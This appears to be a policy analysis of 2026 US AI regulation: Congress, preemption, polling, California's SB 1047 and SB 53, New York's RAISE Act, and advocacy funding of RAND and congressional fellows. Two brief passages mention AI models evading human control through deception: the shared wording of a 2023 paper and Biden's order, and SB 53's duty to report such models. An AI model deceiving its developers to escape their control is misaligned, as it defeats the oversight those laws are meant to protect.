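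But a single member can introduce a bill, and these bills had few sponsors. They are better evidence that the warnings reached some sympathetic lawmakers than that the warnings influenced Congress as a whole. The bill with the best prospects was older. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in early June (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*) and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

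Trahan then rewrote the bill in November. Her version expands the reporting of safety incidents and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Amodei and others had been describing this danger all autumn. Democrats had also won both houses by then, so she no longer needed to concede as much to Republicans. Obernolte had not accepted the changes. The timing does not show whether the warnings or the new majority led her to rewrite the bill, and she may have needed both.

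The argument over preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, shows how much the election mattered. The administration had tried several ways to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025, a legislative framework in March 2026, and a policy statement on which the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July. None of these is a statute. The June draft would have overridden state laws on frontier developers for three years. Trahan's rewrite would have federal law set only a minimum, leaving stricter state laws in force.

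This was a defeat for the technology industry, but resistance to preemption began long before the campaign. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some Republicans also oppose preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, the industry's representative on the same panel, wanted one national standard, arguing that differing state rules would burden small businesses most. By 4 December Congress had not agreed on preemption or on whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

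Congress moved faster on two related subjects. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for electricity customers from data centre costs. After the Nvidia scandal, House leaders of both parties backed adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. On the danger of losing control of AI, the most concrete bipartisan result was a new caucus of more than two dozen House members, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

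The next Congress will find it easier to pass a bill than to override a veto by Trump. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes if a minority tries to block them, so Democrats will need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

### Public opinion had already turned

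By election day, two-thirds of voters thought that AI would harm society more than help it, according to the NBC exit poll, as reported by NDTV Profit. Most Americans already viewed AI negatively before the campaign began, so the poll does not show by itself that months of warnings changed public opinion.

An NBC survey of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, found that 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). NBC's figure rose about ten points in the eight months from that survey to its exit poll. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen 11 points in just under a year, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The comparison is rough, partly because NBC asked different questions of different groups in its two polls, but it gives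 no clear sign that opinion turned against AI much faster during the loudest warnings than before.

Many of the people whom the exit poll counts as pessimists might have chosen a middle option if NBC had offered one. Gallup (2026) did offer one, and 52% of respondents said AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Only 39% said it does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but no higher than the 40% who said so in 2023.

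Support for regulation was equally well established. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. An AP-NORC poll in September, after the Hugging Face attack and in the same month as Amodei's essay, found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". The questions are too different to show a trend, but the campaign was clearly not needed to create a majority for caution.

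The public did come to see AI as a more important issue. In a late January survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, but it had gained more in a year than any other. Navigator, a progressive polling project, later found that the share of people who called AI a priority had risen from 7% to 21%. In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called it a "major" factor.

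It is less certain what the 56% had in mind. Voters could have answered "crucial" because they were angry about a local data centre or because they feared extinction from AI. Crowell & Moring says the question covered AI and data centres together, but Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the same percentages for data centres alone. It also reports that voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as higher concerns.

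### Catastrophe, jobs and electricity bills

Fear of catastrophe is common and predates the campaign. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that most Americans held that view six months after ChatGPT appeared. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found both this fear and worry about work, which extends well beyond people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that this worry was about equally common across ages and levels of education. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults about data centres.

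| Worry | Finding | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to civilisation | 61% believe AI could be one | Reuters, May 2023 |
| Loss of control | 67% expect consequences that people cannot control | Ipsos, August 2025 |
| Jobs in general | 71% fear that AI will put too many people out of work permanently | Ipsos, August 2025 |
| Jobs at home | 53% fear for their own job or that of someone in their household | Reuters, June 2026 |
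| Education | 64% expect more harm than good | Quinnipiac, March 2026 |
| Local data centres | 65% oppose having one in their community | The Conversation, August 2026 |

These figures suggest that people other than billionaires also worry about losing control of AI. But majority concern is not enough to change policy, because people can easily tell a pollster that AI might end civilisation and then vote on other issues, such as petrol prices. Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, when this fear had been widespread for well over a year, and suffered no obvious political harm.

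People could vote against data centres near them. In the August survey, people explained their opposition in their own words, and 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale. Concern about safety was therefore a small part of the anger about data centres. Voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures that the survey researchers counted, including an outright ban on building data centres in Ohio.

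The fears may also reinforce one another. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. People may oppose data centres because they distrust AI, or come to distrust AI because of a noisy data centre nearby.

Politicians used the warnings in ways that the people who issued them may not have expected. After winning re-election in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff turned a claim about extinction into an attack on the rich, saying that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own creation could wipe out humanity. His audience was receptive because many Americans already distrusted the companies' motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* surveyed 1,690 adults in June, and 43% thought the rules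 proposed by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, but "serious harm" can include job losses as well as the end of civilisation.

None of these polls shows whether a warning of catastrophe changes anyone's mind. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see either such a warning or one about jobs or bills, then ask both groups about regulation, and ask again a few weeks later. Polls taken during the campaign cannot separate the effect of Amodei's essay from that of the Hugging Face attack, because most people who heard of one probably heard of the other.

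Voters may still give risk advocates what the president refused them. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, said members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of the money spent by opponents of regulation, according to a syndicated report published by NDTV Profit. Lawmakers who fear voters angry about data centres may well support rules on frontier models too, since opposing data centres and regulating models both look like standing up to the AI industry. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he also called for a pause in AI development. His win gives advocates of a pause a vote in Congress, even if most of his voters were thinking about data centres.

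## Whether federal and state rules match what advocates had proposed

No American government has adopted a pause in AI development, so campaigners for a pause score very low on preference attainment, a measure that compares a policy with what a group asked for. Other risk advocates asked for licences, compulsory tests or published safety plans, and some of those requests resemble existing rules. How closely they match depends on details, many of which advocates had written down three years before Mythos.

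### What advocates asked for in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed, including Bengio, Musk and Marcus.

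The signatories also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic material, outside audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter does not mention hacking, the danger that officials cited most often in 2026.

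A more detailed plan followed in July. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a process for writing safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so it was not purely a campaigners' document. Not every author endorsed every claim in it.

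Licensing was the strictest form of enforcement they considered. A developer would need the government's permission to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps also to develop one, because thieves could steal a model before its release and a company could use one internally without ever selling it. But the authors wanted licences only for the most dangerous activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risks justified. They also warned against rushing, and said a regulator without enough experts was more likely to be captured by the companies it regulated.

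The paper outlines what should happen to a model after testing. If testers find no severe risk, the developer may release it freely. If they are unsure, the developer releases it but monitors it closely, perhaps for a year. If a model has some severe risks and some safe uses, the developer may sell it with tested safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. A model stays off the market only if nobody can reliably reduce its severe risks.

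It seems the paper would have allowed Fable 5 to be sold with its safeguards. When new information appears after a release, the paper proposes repeating the risk assessment and updating the safeguards. In June 2026, the government instead forced the model off the market before working with Anthropic on better safeguards.

Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, also called for licensing in 2023, in remarks that Anderljung and colleagues quote. He wanted security guarantees before companies deployed powerful models, and he wanted the government to be able to say that the most capable tools "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors". No other proposal from that year comes as close to the June directive. But Matheny was worried about developers who publish trained models for anyone to download, whereas the directive stopped Canadians and Anthropic's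 own foreign engineers from using a model that stayed on the company's computers.

The clearest sign that the 2023 paper influenced federal policy is the wording of Biden's order. The paper lists "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" as an example of a dangerous capability. Less than four months later, Biden's order described models that permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Both texts also mention non-experts who design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons. The order's drafters may have used the paper, or both texts may have borrowed from an earlier one, but the two groups are unlikely to have written nearly the same phrase independently. This shared wording is much better evidence of influence than a general similarity of aims. Trump's order of June 2026 has no similar passage.

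### The proposals beside the June policy

During the dispute, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also asked for a power to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The table combines this request with the essay Amodei published two days earlier.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 | Anthropic, June 2026 | June order | June directive |
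|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement among companies, or else a government moratorium | Binding standards, with licences if needed | New statute | Executive order setting up a voluntary scheme | Existing export-control law |
| Published criteria | Shared safety protocols | Standards that many parties write and update | Yes | No; the hacking benchmark is classified | No |
| Who decides | Companies, or governments if they fail to agree | A regulator the authors leave unnamed | Government, after tests by a third party | NSA director decides which models count; developers decide on release | Commerce Department |
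| Appeal | Not discussed | No procedure, but a call for fairness | A "fair" process, without details | No enforceable rights | Company may apply for a licence |
| Training or release | Training | Release, and possibly training | Release | Release | Access after release |
| Dangers | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons, disinformation, hacking, loss of control | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Hacking | Foreign military intelligence |

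Like the proposals, the federal measures give the government a part in deciding when a dangerous model reaches the public. This is a major similarity, but there are few others. The order covers one of the four dangers in the 2023 paper and leaves out the one that worries risk advocates most. The directive uses a law that nobody in the table had proposed using for this purpose.

Both measures differ from the proposals especially in their lack of criteria. The order lets the government help choose which "trusted partners" receive a model early, but Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. The directive had no technical standard. Besides the regulation on military intelligence, Commerce relied on a provision that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security, according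 to the Harvard Law Review, and the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

Companies that object to a decision have little protection under either measure. The text the White House published disclaims any right enforceable against the government in court. Under the directive, Anthropic could apply for a licence, but its customers had to sue. MLex (2026) summarises the complaint of one customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had a contract to use it. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under two statutes on exports and economic emergencies, and had broken administrative procedure law.

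The request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 would be hard to place in the table because officials cited no legal basis, published no criteria and offered no procedure. None of the proposals describes a request like this.

Scores for preference attainment depend on the starting point. The first draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, companies asked for 14, and Trump signed a version with 30, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). If the draft is the starting point, the distance between the companies' request and the policy shrank from 76 days to 16, so the companies score 60 out of a possible 76, a large victory. But there was no such period before the draft, and if the starting point is zero days, the distance grew from 14 to 16 and the companies score −2, a slight defeat.

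How closely policy matches the advocates' proposals also depends on the issue. Between April and July, policy moved towards all the advocates' positions on whether the government should have any part in releases, but it did not move on training, the subject of the pause letter.

### How advocates judged the federal policy

Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the June order "an important step in the right direction", Geo News reports. He said voluntary frameworks were not enough and the government needed the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Senator Sanders was glad that Trump had admitted the danger but said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider.

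The companies were happier with the order. Altman said it "gets the balance right", Google called it an important step forward, and Anthropic also praised it. Judging by these statements, the order came closer to what developers wanted than to what campaigners wanted, though Anthropic belongs to both groups.

Some evidence supports Steinhauser's distrust of voluntary schemes. Sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to Biden's White House, starting in 2023. When researchers checked them two years later, the companies scored 52% on average, and eleven scored zero on securing their models' weights, according to a newsletter article, *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. The June order might work better, since Mondaq says it is apparently meant to get much the same result as compulsory approval by persuading companies to volunteer. But officials can easily abuse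 a scheme that works because companies are afraid to refuse.

The directive had the power that Aguirre thought the order lacked, but advocates disliked it more. Transformer wrote that the government's new power over releases was "akin to what many AI safety advocates — Anthropic included — have long advocated for". It also called the arrangement the worst version of a licensing regime, because the decision was arbitrary, came after customers were already using the model, and followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Because of the quarrel with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials had acted for safety reasons.

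Mowshowitz called the way officials approved GPT-5.6 customers "maximally terrible" because they were deciding case by case, in private and for political reasons. He still welcomed that the government was apparently not just trying to cripple Anthropic, and that it had abandoned its earlier policy of imposing no restrictions and gathering no information. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, compared the new system to CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, and said the country had gone from no AI regulation to this "in about a week".

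The commentator Andrew Curran, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the delays were neither a pause nor a victory for safety. He said the government had slowed the release of models but not their training, so the public would fall steadily further behind what the companies had internally. He also expected Chinese developers, who he said were about nine months behind, to start catching up with the models on sale.

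Mowshowitz agreed that development would continue at the same speed but was less alarmed about China. If each American release waited two months, the lead over Chinese models on the market would shrink from nine months to seven and then stay there. He also expected the delay for the public to stay constant, while Curran expected it to grow. Both could be right, because a fixed delay keeps the gap at two months, but two months of progress makes a bigger difference if progress speeds up.

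Curran's point resembles an objection to licensing that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made in July 2023 when he attacked the proposals of Anderljung and colleagues. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that anyone with full access to a powerful model has far more power than people who are allowed to use only a restricted service based on it. He argued that rules keeping full models inside a few companies would therefore concentrate power dangerously, and that others would try to obtain the models by theft, bribery or blackmail. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and to require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure.

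A true pause would avoid part of this problem, because companies would stop training stronger models even for their own use. Howard's preferred policy would avoid it by letting everyone have the models. The June 2026 policy limited release but not training, so it widened the gap Howard feared and did not give the pause campaigners the delay they wanted.

### Whether advocates are disowning their own result

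Opponents of regulation suspect that advocates helped bring about the restrictions and rejected them only after they turned out badly. Aguirre's statement is among the best evidence for this. He asked for a power to block releases on national security grounds, and within ten days the government had forced a model off the market on those grounds. If the directive had come with published criteria and worked smoothly, advocates would probably have claimed some credit for it.

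Advocates had published the conditions that the directive failed to meet long before anyone could have wanted to escape blame for it. By July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had asked for agreed standards, expert regulators and repeated risk assessments, and had cautioned governments against hurrying. Transformer and Anthropic rejected the way officials had used the power, but neither withdrew its support for government oversight of dangerous models.

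Advocates can less easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the abuse. Howard had warned in 2023 that a licensing board would become "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and that licensing would invite regulatory capture. Mowshowitz pointed out the risk of arbitrary control when he reluctantly supported the June order. People who ask for a new government power know that others will use it. If their request helped officials take that power, they share some responsibility for the foreseeable results, even if they had asked for safeguards.

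Holding advocates responsible for the rules depends on a causal claim, which a match between the rules and their proposals cannot establish. The advocates' complaints do help to measure how close that match is. If they had designed the policy, or if officials had followed their plans closely, they would have had much less to complain about.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Advocates' role in state laws is easier to trace. In California, official analyses name the outside organisations that sponsor a bill, and the legislature publishes every amended version.

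State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the economic policy group Economic Security California Action. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million to train.

The version the legislature passed required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers judged the risk themselves and needed nobody's approval, so this was not licensing, but the state's attorney general could sue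 them if they judged it badly.

Opponents had already weakened the bill by then. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic had proposed some of these changes. *Three Calls* overstates the company's position by describing it as a public supporter of the bill. Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. Anthropic warns of AI catastrophe but helped remove provisions that safety campaigners had asked for, so advocates did not share a single position even in Sacramento.

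OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did venture capitalists, open-source developers and several Democratic members of Congress. *Three Calls* also attributes the opposition to a $140 million network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The group it names, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, almost a year after the bill failed.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Howard had made a similar argument the year before, when he asked governments to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Newsom may not have taken the argument from Howard, since many of the bill's opponents were also making it.

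On the day of the veto, Newsom also said he would take advice from a group of academics. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended making developers disclose more and having outsiders verify the disclosures. Wiener used it in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with another advocacy group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed.

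SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It neither requires a shutdown mechanism nor bans releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. An earlier version required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement in the bill's last weeks. According to *Three Calls*, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers include Google, Amazon and Meta, concluded that the law "does not impose any meaningful safety duty".

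The statute is somewhat stricter than the same article claims. According to the article, companies do not have to report anything until someone has died or a catastrophe has occurred. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their own models.

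These clauses cover two concerns that federal policy had left out in June, loss of control and the period before a model reaches the public. But they only require developers to report information, so a developer that reports a danger may still go ahead.

### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Three Calls*, relying on people who had seen the marked-up bill, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then crossed out much of the text and substituted wording that Axios called "nearly verbatim" SB 53. Negotiators later restored the shorter deadline for reporting incidents and raised the fines.

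| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of training, so at least $30 million | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Advocates in California and New York first asked for laws that would bar developers from releasing dangerous models, but the laws they got require disclosure. New York's final fines are three times California's but a tenth of what its legislature had approved.

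A law can also match what advocates proposed because it was copied from another state's law. New York's RAISE Act, as signed, resembles what SB 53's sponsors wanted in California, largely because Hochul started from California's text. Developers had a reason to welcome that, whatever they thought of the rules, because following one set of duties costs less than following two. SB 53's sponsors may therefore have influenced New York's law without persuading anyone in the state's government.

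The argument has since turned to audits. In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed compulsory outside audits in a state bill for the first time, in Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also backed. The requirement resembles the 2023 pause letter's call for "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem", but *Three Calls* points out that auditors would examine a company's safety plan, not its models. A developer whose plan ignored a known danger could pass by following that plan. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted outside experts to have enough access to test the model itself.

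Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned who would do such checking. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and its original version gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for both certification and liability, so that version would have provided the first while weakening the second. Whether it counts as a success for them depends on which they valued more.

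The White House was trying to stop state laws of this kind a few months before it began to restrict models itself. The order Trump signed in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. According to *Three Calls*, the order also threatened the states' shares of $42 billion in federal broadband money, including California's $1.8 billion. If the administration had wanted to adopt the advocates' programme, it could have copied the California law they had sponsored. Instead, it attacked such laws and then improvised a harsher policy out of export controls.

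### Why a match is not proof of influence

The state laws are much closer in design to what advocates proposed than the federal policy is. They are statutes with published duties, and SB 53 covers loss of control and some use of models inside companies. But both states dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. The federal government did block a release, but without the statute, criteria or tests that advocates had wanted to accompany that power. Advocates who care most about stopping dangerous releases might prefer the federal policy, while those who care most about lawful and predictable rules would prefer California's.

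California's SB 53 matches its sponsors' proposals well partly because, after the veto, they backed a bill that Newsom was more likely to sign. The law includes nearly everything they asked for in 2025, apart from the audits, but much less than two of the same groups had asked for a year earlier. This method would therefore give a high score to a group that requested only what it could get, even if the group had no influence.

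Several other participants could claim that SB 53 matched their wishes. Newsom's academic advisers had recommended disclosure, Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and companies that had fought SB 1047 escaped that bill's strictest duties. The law fits all these wishes about equally well, so the match cannot show whose preferences mattered.

The sequence of events is better evidence that risk advocates influenced SB 53 than the law's resemblance to their proposals. The sponsors' first bill, SB 1047, reached Governor Newsom, who vetoed it but commissioned advice the same day. The advisers recommended disclosure, and the senator who had written SB 1047 built their recommendations into SB 53. Without the first bill, Newsom probably would not have assembled a group of advisers at that time. He might have signed some other transparency law eventually, since other states were also considering AI rules.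 Still, public records support nearly every step of the case for the advocates' influence, and that case would be strong even if the final text had matched their wishes less closely.

No similar chain connects the advocates to the federal decisions of 2026. The poor match between their proposals and the federal policy is strong evidence against the claim that they designed it, but they may still have influenced the decision to have one. Officials could have taken from them only the general idea that a government may stop a release, which a comparison of clauses would miss. Advocates would have needed a way to get that idea to the few people who decided, and opponents of regulation think the advocates' money and former colleagues provided one.

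## Whether money and staff gave advocates access

Most accounts of the advocates' network in Washington go back to a series of articles that Brendan Bordelon wrote for Politico, starting in October 2023. He wrote mainly about Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Opponents of regulation still rely on this series, but the articles describe Washington under Biden, so they are better evidence about Biden's order than about anything Trump's officials did in 2026.

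### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the October 2023 article, which was about staff. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

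The best-known programme is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains fellows and pays them while they work for a host office. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's organisations, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies their funders care about.

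Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. According to The New American, a magazine hostile to the programme, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said the foundation was separate from Horizon and denied that it had a say in choosing or placing fellows. He acknowledged that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship while working as consultants to the foundation.

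Horizon's claim about its donors is hard to check. The two largest grants it received in 2024 were $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Grantable's compilation of tax filings. Both charities manage donor-advised funds. Donors recommend gifts from these accounts, but the filings name only the charity that holds the account. The filing lists the larger grant's purpose as "health".

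Outside bodies have long lent staff to Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists programmes run by chemists, earth scientists, child psychiatrists and nutritionists. TechCongress has placed 130 technologists on Capitol Hill, 30 of whom became permanent staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The Examiner counted only fifteen Horizon placements in Congress, nine of them with Republicans. The comparison does more to rebut the complaint that the practice is sinister than the complaint that it favours one side, because Horizon's first funder had firmer views on AI policy than a chemists' society is likely to have.

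The fellows probably had the most access in the autumn of 2023, when they worked for the senators in charge of AI legislation and a sympathetic president was in office. Congress still has not passed a licensing law, so that access was not enough to produce one, though the fellows may have influenced hearings or individual clauses.

### RAND and Biden's order

Bordelon made a stronger claim in December 2023, this time linking an organisation to a particular text. He reported that staff of the research organisation RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order, and had worked especially on section 4, which contains the duty to report on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, repeated these findings in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.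 Cruz also found in the order all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's centre for technology and security policy, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed it.

Cruz, a partisan opponent of the order, wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, and spent much of his letter on alleged censorship of social media, which is beside the point. He also did not mention a weakness in his comparison. If RAND was already helping with the draft in September, Alstott may have recommended some things because he knew the White House was planning them.

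RAND has confirmed part of the story. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Examiner. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that a spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, defended the work as research on important topics that RAND shares with others. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not contradict Bordelon's reporting about his staff.

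The order's phrase about evading human control closely resembles one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that proposed standards and licences. The phrase may have entered the order through RAND's drafts, and reading them would settle that. Even without their text, the evidence that RAND influenced Biden's order is much stronger than any evidence connecting an advocacy group to the decisions of 2026. It includes named people, the existence of written drafts, an admission and a matching result.

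Whether the money caused any of this is a separate question. Cruz cited $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023. The foundation's records show the same total in two gifts, and it made further gifts later.

| Date | Gift to RAND | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
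| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and the research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, research, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

The larger 2023 gift, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, dates from the month Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. The April gift could have. Open Philanthropy said it made that gift because it admired Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, including in the White House, and it let him decide how to spend the money. Since Open Philanthropy already liked his work, the gift did not buy his opinions, but it gave him the means to hire more people who shared them.

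Matheny's time in the White House raises the same difficulty. He had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. After joining Biden's staff in 2021, he recruited Ben Buchanan, a senior member of the think tank, who later helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Buchanan was hired, based on records the newspaper obtained under freedom of information law. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend their employees to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month, so in this case taxpayers covered the salary.

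Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Moskovitz did have a financial interest because he was an early investor in Anthropic, which later urged Trump to keep the chip controls. In 2025 Moskovitz moved that stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

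### What remained after January 2025

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and Biden's AI officials lost their jobs. According to Pirate Wires, most of the senior officials went to universities and think tanks, and a few went to AI companies. The advocates' best-documented access to the White House came through Matheny, Buchanan and RAND's help with drafting, and it depended on an administration that wanted their advice.

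Their donations continued after Trump took office, with at least $12.5 million of the gifts in the table going to RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records the gift of May 2025. The $10 million given in September was for a project called Canary, whose purpose includes sharing test results with policymakers, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the grant record. Research of this kind could have helped officials see pre-release testing as normal. But no account of the June order mentions this research, and the government was already running such tests itself.

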